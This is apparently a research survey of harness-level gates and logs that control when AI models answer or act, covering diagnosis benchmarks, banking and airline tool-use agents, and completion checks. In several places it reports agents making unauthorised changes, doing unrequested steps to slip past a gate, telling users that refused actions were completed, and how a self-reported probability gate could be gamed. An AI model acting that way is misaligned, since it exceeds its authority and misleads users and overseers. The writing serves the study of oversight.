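With an autoregressive model, researchers need a probe or repeated interruptions to estimate when an answer settled. The software that runs a diffusion model can log the pass at which each token became permanent. An overseer can use the log to spot replies where the answer settled before the reasoning printed above it, and a program could regenerate them with a gate. Yeom's results make this look worthwhile for arithmetic, but Yeom hasn't tested it as a routine check.

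The log shows when the model committed to an answer, which can be well after its prediction settled. In Kim and Choi's main V*Bench runs, LaViDa's top prediction for the answer stopped changing at pass 6 of 64, on average, but the model didn't commit to it until pass 24. When the prediction settled, 89.4% of the canvas before the answer was still blank, compared with 1.7% in runs with blocks of eight. In those runs, however, the software couldn't record a prediction for the answer until the model reached its block, so the model may have favoured that answer earlier. A gate likewise controls when the answer becomes permanent, so a late commitment in the log doesn't prove that the model was undecided until then.

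DiffusionGemma's log would also be coarser. Asaria and colleagues found that the model commits to an average of 13 to 26 tokens at once on maths, code and open-ended requests, so the log couldn't show the order of tokens within a batch. The model also took tokens back 4,524 times in 600 replies. The log would have to include these reversals, because the finished text doesn't show them or the order in which the model committed to tokens.

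## Diagnosis systems that may not submit until the evidence suffices

A surrounding program can also control when a model submits its answer, whatever the model has written so far. This control suits diagnosis because the evidence arrives in stages and a hasty answer can harm a patient. Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on a diagnosis before gathering enough information.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five leading models for this fault. The study took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. On those questions, the models could abstain but still chose one of the remaining options 55–81% of the time. A stricter prompt required them to abstain unless they were highly confident and told them, "It is always safer to withhold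 judgment than to guess". This lowered the range to 29–65%. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29%, but also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on average, across MedQA and a similar African test.

No further evidence could have made those altered questions answerable, so they test whether a model declines to answer, not whether it waits until it has enough evidence. The researchers' open-ended test is closer to a consultation, and there the models responded much more reliably to signs of danger than to missing information. When physicians judged that a patient's question lacked context but showed no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more in 73–96% of cases. When the question suggested an emergency, they failed to direct the patient to urgent care in 5–36% of cases.

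Telling a model to wait can also make it wait too long. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) showed models 1,048 psychiatric notes, each revealed in up to five sections. Two psychiatrists had already marked the earliest section that could support a diagnosis. With no instruction about waiting, the models made most of their diagnoses too early, and these were less accurate than the ones they made on time. When invited to ask for more information or abstain, they made more diagnoses at the right point but missed many others altogether.

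### Cases revealed one finding at a time

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu et al., 2026) introduces MedEVM, a larger test of timing. It has 1,050 cases from published medical reports, each with ten possible diagnoses and about 26 findings. The program reveals one finding per turn, and the model replies with a short JSON object to request the next finding or submit a diagnosis. A submission is final. The prompt instructs the model to submit as soon as the evidence rules out every other option.

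Let C(t) be the set of diagnoses still compatible with the first t findings, and y* the correct one. The sufficiency boundary is the first turn at which only the correct diagnosis remains:

t* = the smallest t for which C(t) = {y*}

In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing hearing in one ear for a year. His eardrum is dull and thick, and surgeons find a clay-like substance and brown fluid behind it. All of this could fit an ordinary build-up of fluid. The ninth finding is a tissue sample full of branching fungal threads, which identifies a fungus ball, so t* = 9. A model that answers "fungus ball" at the seventh finding has submitted the correct diagnosis before the evidence suffices.

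To score timing separately from correctness, the researchers set s(t) to 1 once the evidence is sufficient, and c(t) to 1 when the model submits. The mismatch at each turn is

m(t) = |s(t) − c(t)|

which is 1 if the model submits too early or keeps waiting when it could answer.

Three commercial models independently placed the boundary, and the researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same finding. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases and accepted 94%. Their own placements typically differed by about one turn, so submitting one turn early is weak evidence of a mistake.

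These are the results for five of the nine models tested, as shares of all cases:

| Model | Submitted before t* | At t* | After t* | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 37.0% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8% | 43.7% | 6.8% | 33.7% |

The models least likely to submit early were also among the most likely never to answer. Allowing a margin of two turns improved the measured timing, but Qwen3-8B still submitted early in 96% of cases.

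Lack of medical knowledge explains only part of this. Feng and colleagues took the cases where a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early and gave the model the findings up to t* in a new context, without its earlier answer. It then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49–78% of these cases, depending on the model.

### Thinking mode and the order of the findings

The researchers also ran seven of the nine models with thinking mode on, which raised their early submission rates to between 94.1% and 99.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy also fell in every other model except Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was already too low to fall much.

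Asking for more reasoning therefore did the opposite of what a developer would want. This may be because training rewards these models for reasoning their way to an answer, and the first few findings are enough for a plausible argument. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation. The effect may also depend on the models or on the turn-by-turn format, because Presacan and colleagues found no such uniform shift when they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more. Its diagnoses became more accurate, but it still abstained too often on cases with enough evidence.

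The order of the findings also mattered. The researchers shuffled only the findings before t*, so a model that waited until t* would have the same evidence either way. The outcome changed in 29.0–52.9% of comparisons, counting a switch between answering and not answering as a change. Much of this comes from stopping early, because a model that submits at the fourth finding has seen different findings in each order. When both runs reached t*, the outcome differed in at most 20.6% of comparisons.

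General instability probably explains some of the remaining difference. Reassigning the letters A to J among the diagnoses changed 9.7–28.8% of outcomes, even though the findings stayed the same. In another test, the program added either a repeat of an earlier finding or a remark such as "The weather is sunny today", and the model's next reply differed between the two in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons.

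### Blocking early submissions

Feng and colleagues next used a gate they call Natural Gate to test whether waiting would have helped. They reran every case in which a model had submitted before t*. Whenever the model tried to submit early, the program treated the attempt as a request for the next finding and left the attempted diagnosis out of the conversation, so the model did not see it afterward. At t* the gate opened without any notice to the model, which could then submit or keep waiting.

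| Model | Cases with an early submission | Accuracy on them, no gate | Accuracy on them, gated | Gain over all 1,050 cases, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4% | 67.8% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 |

Accuracy on the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points across the nine models. The gate turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong or missing one in at most 6.2% of those cases.

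No deployed system could use this gate, because it opens when the evidence has narrowed to one disease, and the annotators found that point by working backward from the correct diagnosis. The experiment measures how much early submission harms diagnosis, and so how much a practical gate could help by preventing it.

A program can wait for the whole record without knowing t*. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, did this by controlling access order. They split 1,035 cases into parts and showed the diagnostic question either at the start, with an instruction to wait for enough information, or only with the last part. These are three models' scores on the cases from MedQA:

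| Model | Whole case at once | Question first, first answer | Question first, final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Models could revise their answers in this test, and the two OpenAI models recovered almost completely after answering too early. Med42, a model trained for medicine, recovered only partly. Its final score was about 11 points lower than when it was not asked a question early, which suggests that its first diagnosis influenced how it used the later evidence.

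In MedEVM, t* falls at the 21st finding on average, so a program that waited for the whole record would need only about four more findings. In a clinic, those could be four more tests, and some might be invasive. The man with the fungus ball needed exploratory surgery before anyone could take the decisive sample. A practical gate therefore has to estimate from the evidence so far whether more is worth getting.

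### Proposal, witness, citation check and controller

Feng and colleagues built one such system, EVD-Harness. A harness is the program that manages a model's calls and controls what happens to its replies. EVD-Harness runs the same steps each time a new finding arrives.

The system first adds the finding to a complete, numbered record of the patient's evidence. It then searches a reference collection that a model compiled beforehand from other published cases. The collection's pages cover diseases that doctors confuse with each other, including what they have in common and which finding separates them.

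The proposal call receives the patient's record, the reference pages, the ten options and a record of what the harness did on the last two turns. It returns a diagnosis or a request to wait. If it proposes a diagnosis, the harness calls the same model again in a separate context, as a witness. The witness receives the proposed diagnosis and the same evidence and reference pages. It must explain which findings favour this diagnosis over the others, name any missing information that could change the choice, and vote to accept or wait. It must also supply citations, each with the number of a finding and a passage copied from it.

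Ordinary code then checks that every cited passage appears word for word in the finding with that number. If the witness accepted the diagnosis but a citation fails, the model gets one chance to repair it. Finally, a controller decides whether to submit:

V = 1 if S = 1 and Q is non-empty and every citation in Q matches the record; otherwise V = 0

Q is the set of citations. S is 1 when the witness has accepted the diagnosis, explained the distinguishing evidence and reported no important gaps. The harness submits at the first turn where V = 1. Before then, it records a wait, even if the model has already proposed a diagnosis.

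The code can guarantee that a quotation is real, but the model still judges whether the quoted evidence is sufficient. This witness is also less independent than the one in Lai and Huang's image experiment, which never received the misleading caption. Here the witness receives the diagnosis it is reviewing, so it can look for supporting findings, and its explanation may be a post-hoc justification of that diagnosis.

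### Where the gain came from

The harness raised the accuracy of all five models that Feng and colleagues tried it on. Cases without an answer count as wrong:

| Model | Accuracy | Submitted before t* | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% → 75.6% | 50.2% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9% → 68.4% | 22.3% → 17.8% | 39.3% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 62.9% | 36.0% → 14.4% | 16.4% → 6.0% |
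| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 20.4% | 5.3% → 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% → 85.3% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 59.8% → 8.4% |

(The starting points differ from the earlier experiment, where Kimi-K2.6 submitted early in 17.0% of cases, so the two sets of figures can't be combined.)

Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, mainly because it answered more often with the harness. Hardly any of the gain came from preventing early submissions, which were already rare. The model answered 40.2% of cases without the harness and 91.6% with it. Its accuracy on the cases it answered rose less, from about 85% (34.2/40.2) to about 93% (85.3/91.6).

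In a test on 200 cases, Opus scored 37.5% in the plain setup, where it could see all of its earlier replies, mostly requests to wait. Showing it only the last two replies raised its accuracy to 46.5%. Adding the harness's reply format and bookkeeping, but no witness or reference pages, raised it to 75.0%. With the complete harness, it reached 86.5%, so more than three-quarters of the gain came without any check on the evidence. The other four models scored slightly worse with the same stripped-down harness than in the plain setup, and their gains came from the witness and the reference pages.

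The researchers also removed those two parts separately, on the same 200 cases:

| Model | Complete harness | No witness | No reference pages | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.0% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

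Removing the witness lowered scores by 3.5 to 9.0 points, and removing the reference pages lowered them by 9.0 to 14.5. The pages also prevented more early submissions than the witness did in every model except Opus. With neither part, Qwen3.8-27B submitted early in 52.5% of cases. Adding only the witness lowered that to 47.0%, while adding only the pages lowered it to 19.5%. Knowing which finding separates two diseases seems to have helped the model wait for that finding, so the gate had fewer bad proposals to block.

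Not all of that caution came from the content of the pages. Giving Qwen3.8-27B three random pages raised its accuracy only from 63.0% to 64.0%, but cut its early wrong submissions from 26.0% to 12.5%. A longer prompt may be enough to make a model delay its submission. The larger accuracy gain depended on retrieving relevant pages and organizing them by what distinguishes the candidate diagnoses.

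A witness is useful only when rejecting an answer can lead to more evidence. The DiagnosisArena test gives the whole case at once, so no further findings could arrive, and any answer the witness rejected for good counted as wrong. Removing the witness raised the accuracy of all five models by 2.2 to 7.8 points.

### Refusing to finish under high uncertainty

MedEVM delivers its findings on a fixed schedule, but a diagnostic agent usually has to choose which records to open. Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, gave an agent access to a patient's history, test results and scans, and put a gate on the action that ends the investigation. At every step the agent reports a probability p for each diagnosis it is considering. When it tries to finish, an observer program calculates the entropy of those probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread:

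H = −Σ p · log₂ p

It also calculates coverage, the share of the record's available sections that the agent has opened:

V = sections opened / sections available

The agent may finish only if H is below one threshold and V is above another. Both requirements relax as the investigation goes on, and a step limit prevents it from running forever.

In one case, the small model Ministral3-8B investigated intestinal bleeding. It suspected a Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the intestine that can bleed, but a scan for it came back negative. When the model tried to finish, H was 1.16, just above the limit of 1.15, and the model had opened only 35% of the record, so the observer blocked it. After further checks, H fell to 0.88, the observer let the model finish, and the model correctly diagnosed the diverticulum. When run without the observer, the model stopped early with a wrong diagnosis.

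The benefit was much less clear over many cases. Zeng and colleagues ran seven models on 100 cases from each of three datasets, with and without the observer. The observer never lowered multiple-choice accuracy, but the gain was statistically clear in only three of the 21 comparisons. The largest gain was 18 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 on DiagnosisArena. Qwen3-8B gained 14 points on cases from the medical journal JAMA, where the observer refused it 492 times in 100 cases.

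One weakness is that the gate depends on probabilities the model itself supplies. If the model reports 70%, 20% and 10% for three diagnoses, H is 1.16, and a limit of 1.15 blocks the diagnosis. If it reports 75%, 15% and 10% instead, H is 1.05, which meets that condition without any new evidence. The agent's instructions also include a warning that the observer will block a diagnosis while the probabilities are "too flat". Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a lower H doesn't imply that a diagnosis is correct or that the confidence is justified.

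Coverage is harder to fake because the program counts the sections itself. But it measures which sections the agent opened, not whether the agent used them. It also gives a decisive biopsy the same weight as a family history. The witness in EVD-Harness must at least connect particular findings to the choice between diagnoses.

### Freezing the record before the diagnosis

*Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegle, a system for first appointments that collects the evidence in one stage and interprets it in the next. In the first stage, a coordinating call picks specialists, such as a cardiologist, which are separate calls to the same model. The specialists work in parallel without seeing each other's suggestions, and another call combines these into the next question for the patient and an updated record. The stage continues until every required field has an entry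 or the patient can't supply one.

The program then freezes the record. In the second stage, the specialists propose diagnoses from it but cannot change it or ask more questions. This prevents a model from rewording a symptom to fit a diagnosis it already favors, much as locked notes stopped a judge from revising its observations after choosing a winner.

On 1,500 hospital cases from China, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone diagnosed 25.6% correctly, and Aegle, using the same model, diagnosed 46.9%. But asking the model to reason step by step already raised its score to 39.6%, so the more relevant gain is about seven points. That gain is the combined effect of the specialists, the better questions and the freeze. When Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, removing the structured record lowered the quality of the written notes the most, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, but they did not measure the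 effect on diagnostic accuracy. They also warn that the extra model calls increase costs and make patients wait longer.

Aegle's rule requires a complete form but not sufficient evidence. A complete form can still lack the one test that separates two diseases, and the system can't request that test after the freeze. An early guess can also shape the record before it freezes, because the specialists choose which questions to ask. A specialist that favors a heart diagnosis from the first complaint will ask about the heart, so the record can be one-sided even if every answer in it is accurate.

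### What a clinician can check

EVD-Harness gives a clinician the most specific material to review. Each citation points to exact words in a numbered finding, so a reader can confirm in seconds that the evidence exists and arrived before the submission. The witness must also include an explanation of why that evidence favours the diagnosis over its rivals, which a doctor can judge without knowing how the model reached the diagnosis. If the explanation relies on a reference page, that page lists the published cases it is based on.

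Genuine quotations can still support a wrong conclusion, as with a judge's locked notes. In the fungus case, before the tissue sample arrives, a witness could quote the "dull and thick" eardrum as evidence of an ordinary build-up of fluid, and the citation check would pass. The clinician would have to notice any omitted findings, such as the clay-like substance, and any tests that nobody had done.

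The record of a wrong diagnosis helps to show what kind of gate could have prevented it. *CDEG* (2026) uses a model to sort an agent's wrong diagnoses by whether the evidence it had seen was incomplete, sufficient or conflicting. A gate that makes the agent wait for more evidence can help when the evidence was incomplete, but may change nothing when the agent misread evidence that was already sufficient.

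A log of the rejected proposals would also be useful, because EVD-Harness requests a new proposal after each finding and the log would show when the model first proposed the diagnosis it later submitted. If it proposed the same disease from the third finding to the twenty-first, the gate delayed the submission but may not have changed the decision. The later findings would then have served mainly to justify the decision, and a clinician would have reason to ask whether any of them should have changed the diagnosis.

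## Tool calls that are refused until earlier steps are done

A gate on submitting a diagnosis controls one final action, but an agent that uses tools takes many actions along the way, and some, such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking, are hard to undo. The model requests each action by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to use. The surrounding program runs the tool and puts the result in the model's context, so the program can refuse a call until the agent has made a different call first. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that can't turn on the air conditioning until it has looked up whether the windows are open.

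A phase machine orders tool calls by dividing the task into phases and offering the model only some of the tools in each. A precondition gate also enforces order, but it leaves every tool available and checks each call before running it.

### One request under each design

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin et al., 2026) tested both designs on a customer-service agent for a simulated bank. The agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes anything. Suppose a customer wants to raise their credit limit and dispute a charge.

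The phase machine takes the conversation through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. During triage the model looks up the customer, and the program then moves to verification. There the model records a successful identity check with the "log_verification" tool. During planning the model lists the two requests, and the program sorts them by fixed rules that put the credit limit first. The model then works through the list, and the program moves to confirmation only when the list is empty.

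With the gate, the model chooses its own steps. If it looks up the customer and immediately tries to raise the limit, the program intercepts the call and replies that the customer must be verified first. The model asks the customer for details, logs the verification and tries again, and the call goes through. The gate has only this rule, so it doesn't control which of the two requests comes first.

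### Unauthorised changes, success and cost

The test had 97 tasks, and a task counted as completed only if the bank's database ended in exactly the right state. Lim and colleagues also tested the agent with no added structure, and with skill files, which are written advice on procedure that the program adds to the prompt. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro when it had all the documents it needed:

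| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Skill files | 5.4% | 48.4% | $0.0118 |
| Phase machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
| Precondition gate | 0.0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

With the gate, none of the 467 changes came before verification. The code guarantees that, so the more informative result is that the agent still completed as many tasks. But the 4.3% without the gate is only four tasks out of 93, and Lim and colleagues report the gate for this one model. A harder test would be Claude Haiku 4.5, which made an unauthorised change in 41.7% of tasks without added structure. Skill files cut that to 15.6% and the phase machine to 11.7%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 25.0% to 15.6% and 5.3%. (The count of changes includes transferring the customer to a human, so some of the violations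 may be harmless.)

Lim and colleagues attribute the gate's extra cost to longer conversations, which is hard to believe. If the gate stepped in about as often as the plain agent broke the rule, the longer conversations would have had to add about 31 cents to each affected task, more than thirty times the usual cost. Something else probably differed between the runs.

The violation rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised changes in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer, but in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did.

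### Why the phases let changes through

The phase machine checked whether the agent had verified the customer only in the execution phase, and went back to verification if not. But it inferred the phase from a few recorded facts, and could get it wrong. If the model requested a change while the code placed the conversation in another phase, such as confirmation, nothing checked that call. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash and an imperfect document search, the phase machine raised the share of tasks with an unauthorised change from 2.1% to 9.5%. The gate avoids this problem by checking whether a verification has succeeded before any change, regardless of the phase.

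DeepSeek-v4-Pro also performed worse with the phases. It filled in the right details for 53.3% of its changes, down from 72.2% without them, and the share of tasks in which it made the same failing call at least four times in a row rose from 1.1% to 6.7%. Besides the phases, the phase machine had retry limits and rules about when the model could reply in text, so the test can't show which part caused the decline.

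Despite the test's result, phases would give the same guarantee as the gate if no phase before verification offered a tool that changes anything and the program rejected every call to a tool it hadn't offered.

### Rules that check the booking

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four gates to an airline agent whose tools accept any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. The gates compared each proposed change with the policy and the current database. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

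The researchers then audited five gates, including one they had left out of the main test. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided the blocked call.

| What the gate blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an ineligible booking | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Changing a record before reading it | 90 | 70 | +3 |
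| Breaking the baggage rules | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Breaking the basic-economy rules | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. It is the only gate whose removal lowered success, but success fell by only 2 points out of a total gain of 12, so the removal test supports the claim weakly. One task shows more clearly how the gate helps. A user lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the gate checks the booking instead of relying on what the user says. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16.

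Only the gate that blocks changes to records the agent hasn't read enforces an order of steps. It wrongly blocked 20 calls, and success rose when the researchers removed it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from checking facts about the booking, not from making the agent look things up first.

A correct refusal doesn't always lead the agent to complete the task, either. On one task, the agent repeatedly hit the same gate, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five runs. Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In one such retail test, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, mostly because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

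Checks like these take little compute. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a model to turn a written policy into rules once, in advance, and the gate then needs no model calls while the agent works. A comparison system in which a model read the conversation and judged each change needed 347 calls, and the two systems didn't differ significantly in task success.

### Showing the rules and enforcing them

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how much enforcement adds when a program already tells the model which steps are allowed. Their agent managed a purchasing project in which some steps depended on others. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them redone.

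In one condition the agent had only the conversation. In others, the program showed it an accurate checklist, or told it on each turn what the rules implied for the current request. In the strictest condition, the program gave those instructions and also refused any action that broke the rules. These are the shares of projects completed without a single error:

| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning on |
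|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction on each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

With reasoning on, the difference between instructing and enforcing was not significant. Without reasoning, the larger model's difference was significant only if the scoring counts quoting a completion code while declining a request as an attempt to do the step.

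The gate relies on a record of the project, which a model compiled from the user's description and sometimes got wrong. The larger model missed 68 steps across the gated tests, and the program had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added about two errors per project to the record, success fell from 98% to 41%.

Enforcement lowered scores on a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due. The smaller model scored 63% with only the conversation and 55% with a gate that enforced another call's judgement of what was due. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

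An agent can also satisfy a gate by carrying out steps the user didn't ask for. In a version of the project with working tools, the smaller model sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by carrying out the missing earlier steps and then the requested one. Every call was in a permitted order, so the gate allowed them all. A stricter gate that allowed only the requested step raised success from 88% to 96%.

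### A check before the agent may finish

A program can also check an agent's claim to have finished. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer. When the agent declares a task done, a separate call inspects the saved files and applications. This call receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so the agent's account can't influence the check. In one case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the downloads folder had all 14, but the calendar itself had only eight, and the check sent the agent back to fix it.

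With Claude Opus 4.8, the system completed 26.9% of 108 tasks with the check and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks that could be due to chance. In its final verdicts, the check rejected 8 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it and passed the other 68. Yang and colleagues found that most of the 68 contained a wrong value or a misread instruction. The checking call can work out the value again, but it will reach the same wrong answer if it interprets the sources as the agent did.

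### When a completed step doesn't inform the action

A gate can prove that the agent took a step, but not that the result influenced what it did next. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, 656 cases that test whether agents gather the necessary evidence before acting. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and what the amount is. Looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count.

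In the cases that called for a single action, between 37.0% and 66.9% of attempts came too early, depending on the model and the software running it. When the agents gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations of model and software succeeded at least 93% of the time. This makes a gate look promising, although the cases that agents investigated fully may also have been easier.

Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases and ran three agents on them. The agents still acted in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66, they had called the tool that should have returned the record. The researchers caution that the agents may not have asked for that exact record or noticed it was missing before they acted. A gate that checked only whether the tool had been called could have allowed nearly all of these actions.

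A better gate would check that the record exists, concerns the right charge and meets the conditions for a refund. Even that would show only that the model had access to the evidence, not that it relied on it. The bank's gate has a similar weakness because it accepts whatever the verification tool accepts. If that tool passed details the agent had copied from the bank's own database, the gate would open even though the customer hadn't proved anything.

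An agent may also have settled on a course of action before a gate makes it look further, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could often read the decision to call a tool before the reasoning began. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this over longer runs. They had Llama-3.1-70B research 100 questions ten times each, then compared its activations at the fourth step across the ten runs. Questions with more similar activations also had runs that varied less in length (r = −0.35).

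Much of this can be explained more simply by what the agents read. Runs that found similar documents had similar activations and behaved similarly, and the association disappeared when Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text the agent had read. The activations were also about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Mehta and Datta never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its course. Premature commitment is a plausible reason why a step forced by a gate might change nothing, but these results don't establish it.

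### What refused calls tell an overseer

When tools accept every call, a forbidden change looks like any other successful call. A gate can log the attempt, the rule it broke and the state of the database at the time. In the attack tests in *NOMOS*, no attack succeeded, but the agent sometimes made the call the attacker wanted and the gate blocked it. An overseer who saw only the outcomes might have concluded that the agent had resisted. A phase machine provides less of this evidence, because a model that isn't offered a tool may never try to use it.

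The log also helps find bad rules. Reddy and colleagues compared the baggage gate's refusals with reference solutions and found that 40 of 42 were wrong. A company would have no such solutions for real customers, so someone would have to review a sample of refusals by hand. A long run of identical refusals is easier to spot and suggests either a faulty rule or a stuck agent.

An overseer should also compare the refusals with what the agent told the user. In the purchasing project, the smaller model's replies presented 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. The program had reported each refusal only on the next turn. When Zhang and colleagues added a notice in the same turn, the replies presented none of 89 refused actions as completed. The overseer also needs a record of what the user asked for, because the log still doesn't show necessary steps that the agent never attempted.
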